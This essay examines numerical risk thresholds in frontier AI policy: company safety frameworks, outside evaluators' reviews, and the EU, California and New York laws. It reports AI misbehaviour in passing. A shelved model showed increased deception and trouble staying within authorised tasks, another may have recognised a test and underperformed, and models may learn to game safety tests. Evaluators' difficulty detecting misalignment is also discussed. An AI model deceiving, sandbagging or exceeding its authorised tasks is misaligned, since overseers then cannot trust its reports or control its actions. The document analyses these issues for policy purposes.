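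Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while the safety policy is voluntary, so liability may explain why the news came out in a filing. The episode also fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will declare a threshold crossed more readily when the consequences are milder. Anthropic declared a threshold crossed before anyone could prove it, and it had much less reason to do that when the consequences were severe.

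Meeting the threshold now has fairly mild consequences. The policy commits Anthropic to security research, to keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development, to systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and to Risk Reports that outsiders review. Anthropic had already started much of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, records that the company completed one related goal on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons classifiers. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

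### What outside reviewers could see

In October, METR had reviewed a different part of the August report, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

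The argument that a model is safe mostly because of what it cannot do weakens with every improvement in its capabilities. The company then has to rely on safeguards instead, just as they become harder to test.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR had much wider access for the November work on research automation, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, given what the threshold is meant to guard against, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

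In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that a more basic problem is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell rigorous evaluators from those friendly to the companies. She thinks the industry needs this evidence before it can write safety standards and audit companies against them.

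### OpenAI's shelved model and its "Critical" ratings

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

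OpenAI's decision not to release the model is a strong example of a company giving up a release for safety reasons, but it is not clear that a capability threshold led to the decision. The 2025 framework has no threshold for deception among its tracked abilities. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said only that the model did not meet company standards. If those standards included a fixed pass mark, OpenAI applied something close to a binding rule. Otherwise, its managers made a cautious judgment.

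OpenAI used a published threshold in its cyber ratings, and rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute said this supported OpenAI's rating. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

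OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite its Critical rating. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The ratings at least show that a company will sometimes put one of its own products in the highest category, although this is easier when it can still sell the product.

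### Slowing down by choice

Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training during 2026 after models misbehaved in a series of incidents. Scandal therefore had some effect, but the companies responded mainly by being cautious case by case rather than by publishing stricter thresholds.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

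Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants a slower pace, preferably required by law, and presents Anthropic's steps as a voluntary start. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Nine months after dropping its implied commitment to pause, Anthropic was voluntarily holding back models. Williams and Freund had thought the company unlikely to pause even under that commitment, but it has now partly paused without it. Anthropic can end this delay whenever it likes, without having to show that anything has changed.

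One of the new steps is much more mechanical than the rest. After training any model that advances the frontier of AI abilities, Anthropic will wait at least 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check this by comparing dates, without estimating an acceleration.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day waiting period is far too short to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström wanted the car to stop, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised that figure to 85. He assumes there will be six more generations of models once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, in which case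 the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

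## Numbers in AI law and regulation

California can now fine a large AI company for violating the company's own safety framework. But neither California nor New York nor the European Union has set a limit on how much risk a model may pose, so each company sets its own limit.

A law can use numbers as triggers that determine which companies or models it covers, to define serious harm (for example, as more than 50 deaths), or to cap the probability of that harm. The American nuclear safety goals set caps of this kind, although they are not binding. The main AI laws have numerical triggers, and the two American ones also define serious harm in numbers, but none sets a numerical limit on its probability.

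### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It defines this risk in words, as large-scale effects on such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and gives no number of deaths or sum of money. But it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A company can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

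These companies must assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Act contains little detail on how. The Commission therefore published a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter lets companies set their own limits on risk. Each signatory divides a risk into tiers, normally by what a model can do, and decides which tiers it will accept. According to a guide to the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, signatories commit to using their own criteria to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the March 2025 version dropped an earlier draft's key performance indicators to give companies more flexibility.

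METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, wrote a template for such a framework. The template describes an unacceptable tier as a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. This is circular, and the examples that follow are only suggestions, so a company has to write its own definition.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) says that signatories will often need to use at least the "state of the art". However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code doesn't define the term and that experts disagree on what the state of the art is. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure their models.

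The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering a recall. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignored its own criteria would lose its simplest evidence that it complies with the Act.

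### Why lawmakers chose computing power

A developer can work out roughly how much computing a language model will need before training it:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the model's weights) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

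The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) directs a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to prefer ones that a company can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A trigger based on computing power meets the first two criteria well and the third tolerably, since outsiders can estimate computing power from a model's size and training data. A trigger based on a dangerous ability does badly on all three, because nobody can test for the ability until the model exists and the results are often disputed.

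The main objection is that computing power measures what went into a model, not what it can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below both thresholds, but the model would be just as capable. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

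A model's abilities also depend on how much computing it gets after training, which a count of training operations does not include. In one series of hacking tests, letting models work through ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes computing power as a common initial metric for finding models that need closer examination. This is a reasonable defence of compute thresholds. They are supposed to work as the credit score of 620 did for mortgages, by marking where to look harder, and the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to complete some tests and paperwork. Dangerous models below the threshold are the bigger problem. The EU can designate them individually, but California would have to change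 its definition.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company could therefore train such a model without having to publish a safety framework.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

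Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, these figures don't limit how likely an incident may be. Companies don't have to state a probability, and one could publish a framework that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year while another publishes one that accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans materially misleading statements about whether the developer is complying, and protects safety staff who report serious dangers. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

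The maximum penalty was originally $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. It is now $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

Under this arrangement, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one, because the attorney general can more easily hold a company to a promise to stop at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe than to a promise to keep risk "acceptable." In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of the study that scored twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most of the frameworks were vague before SB 53 passed, so the law did not cause this, but it gives companies little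 reason to be more exact. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher than the amended law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

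The amended RAISE Act, set out in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), copies California's trigger, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

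New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules, mainly about what companies must disclose.

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the amendments, introduced New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) in May. It would require that office to set minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The state, rather than the companies, would then decide how much risk is acceptable, although "unreasonable" is not a numerical limit. The bill was still in committee in June.

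| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Serious harm | Defined in words | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Who limits the risk | The company, under the Code | The company | The company |
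| Must it follow its own criteria? | Signatories of the Code commit to it | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforcement powers due since August | In force | Starts in January 2027 |

### Proposals to limit the risk itself

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The EU and 27 countries said governments would work on such thresholds too.

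In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to use numerical limits on risk. Under one such limit, for instance, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered these limits more principled than capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, but harder to apply reliably. They therefore advised companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to work out which abilities are too dangerous, and base most decisions on tests of those abilities. They thought regulators, not companies, should set the acceptable level in the long run.

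Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave more detailed advice in 2025. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, because both the risk and the effect of safeguards are uncertain. They also say that a company should compare its model with a suitable base case to judge whether the model adds minimal or substantial risk, and that people outside the industry should help choose the thresholds.

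Their idea of an intolerable risk is much wider than the one in the American laws. It includes mass discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which can build up slowly without any single incident that kills 50 people. They admit that estimates for rare disasters may give a broad range rather than a clear line, but they would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data.

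### An expected-harm limit for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the companies' different thresholds into common minimums. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cyber abilities and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold.

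To compare such cases, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack:

harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they start with 80 million attempts a year. A tenth of these succeed and cost $10,000 each, which makes $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would lead to 20 percent more attempts, and that 12 percent of the extra ones would succeed:

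16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. For attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60 percent success rate and $4 million in damage per successful attack, or $12 billion in all. The 60 percent comes from the model's 6 successes in 10 tries.

Ten such calculations add up to $67.9 billion a year, on top of about $500 billion that cybercrime already costs. As a limit they borrow the $1 billion from SB 53. Safeguards would therefore have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what it would be with open public access. The table shows how the estimate changes with who can use the model, and what happens if cybercrime really costs $100 billion or $1 trillion:

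| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

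On these figures, the company could give the model to vetted customers but not to the public. The result for vetted customers depends almost entirely on guesses about how well vetting works, including the assumption that it would remove 99.9 percent of the added harm from phishing. Anterola and colleagues say that these guesses are their own placeholders and that an auditor would have to measure the real values.

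California's SB 53 counts $1 billion in damage from one incident, while this calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A $1 billion cap on that yearly total would let AI increase the world's cybercrime losses by only 0.2 percent. Even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add about $49.9 billion by the same method, nearly all of it from phishing, scams and other common crimes. The cap would therefore keep much weaker models from the public too, and it barely measures the advanced hacking that the companies' thresholds cover.

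Perhaps for this reason, the trigger Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. To avoid reacting to luck, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 40 percent chance of setting off the trigger in 10 attempts and a 79 percent chance in 30.

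They think nobody can yet model the harm from AI that speeds up AI research, so they take another approach to it. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal pace of progress for several months. Anthropic's is twice the normal pace, which they assume lasts a year. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 months of extra progress (4 × 3 and 1 × 12). They propose OpenAI's threshold as a common minimum because it is less demanding. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved at about 2.7 times their earlier pace by the time of Mythos Preview, well short of five times. Like the federal parole grid, this rule is based on what the people it would bind already accept.

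### Why biology got no number

The same formula works for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues found no reliable numbers to put into it. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no useful count of attempts, no success rate and no typical number of casualties.

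Some risk models break a biological attack into stages, from choosing and obtaining an agent to preparing and releasing it, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose a simplified attack has three stages, with invented chances of 0.5 for planning, 0.1 for obtaining the agent and 0.1 for preparing it. The attack would succeed 1 time in 200. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this to 1 in 100, while one that made either of the other two stages certain would raise it to 1 in 20. The result also depends on how many routes an attacker has. With three independent ways of obtaining the agent, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of obtaining it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

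Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. Leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology and human experts about 22 percent, but this doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the work. In a 2024 RAND trial, teams with the language models of the time produced attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The groups were small, so the drop may be due to chance, or the newer model may have recognised the test and given less help than it could.

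Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a future threshold would need, without setting one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each practical stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates, including the uncertainty. A model might exceed the threshold if it doubled the chance of a successful attack in the simulation's more pessimistic results. No published study yet provides those estimates, and even a careful study could not check them against real attacks.

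### How far to trust the estimates

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear reactors fits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for analysts to do this. Jackson and colleagues still want numerical estimates, and describe methods that give a range of risk instead of a single figure, or that update the estimate as tests and incidents add evidence.

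False precision is a related danger. When Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of an attack on a large company, simulating the attack gave 60 percent, while multiplying the chances of success at each step gave 8.4 percent. Using the lower figure would cut their estimate of the extra harm from ransomware from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders, which might cancel much of the added phishing.

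Even a rough estimate supports the case against open public access, because the estimated total would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to meet the $1 billion limit. A much smaller error would change the result for vetted customers. An estimate can therefore be good enough for one decision and useless for another, which is an argument for using these numbers only in some rules.

Supporters of risk limits also point out that a company without a number has still chosen a level of risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that it does so through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can't see the level or notice when it changes. This is the strongest reply because it applies however bad the estimates are. But it supports publishing an estimate more than making one binding, since a wrong figure in a public report invites criticism, while one in a law can result in a ban on a safe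 model or approval of a dangerous one.

### Gaming and the race between developers

Any limit gives companies a reason to produce favourable results. A developer could run fewer tests, give the model less computing time, or delay a release so that progress looks slower. The German doctors gamed a much simpler formula by reporting dialysis that never happened. Fixing the test conditions in advance would help, as would giving outside auditors access to the company's records. Anterola and colleagues concede that no existing body could enforce a common threshold, and that SB 53 only punishes companies for breaking their own thresholds.

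Competition could also raise the limits, especially if companies count only marginal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same danger between countries. They argue that talk of an arms race with China has let the AI industry, rather than democratic institutions, decide how much risk the public should bear. Because Americans worked out their nuclear safety limits during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union, Khlaaf and Myers West think rivalry doesn't justify lower standards. They add that unreliable AI in military systems and infrastructure would give an adversary an advantage.

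A common minimum would partly address this, since no company would lose business to a less careful competitor under the same law. But it would not bind developers in countries without such a law. Khlaaf and Myers West would also have reason to object to the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues derived from the companies' own wording, because those thresholds start from what the industry has already agreed to.

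### Britain and Washington

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a numerical limit on risk, though disclosure and independent checks could supply some of the evidence that a limit would need. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill.

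The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is less willing to regulate AI. In early November, President Trump said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

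His administration has also opposed the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove California's duty to follow a published framework without replacing it with any limit on risk.
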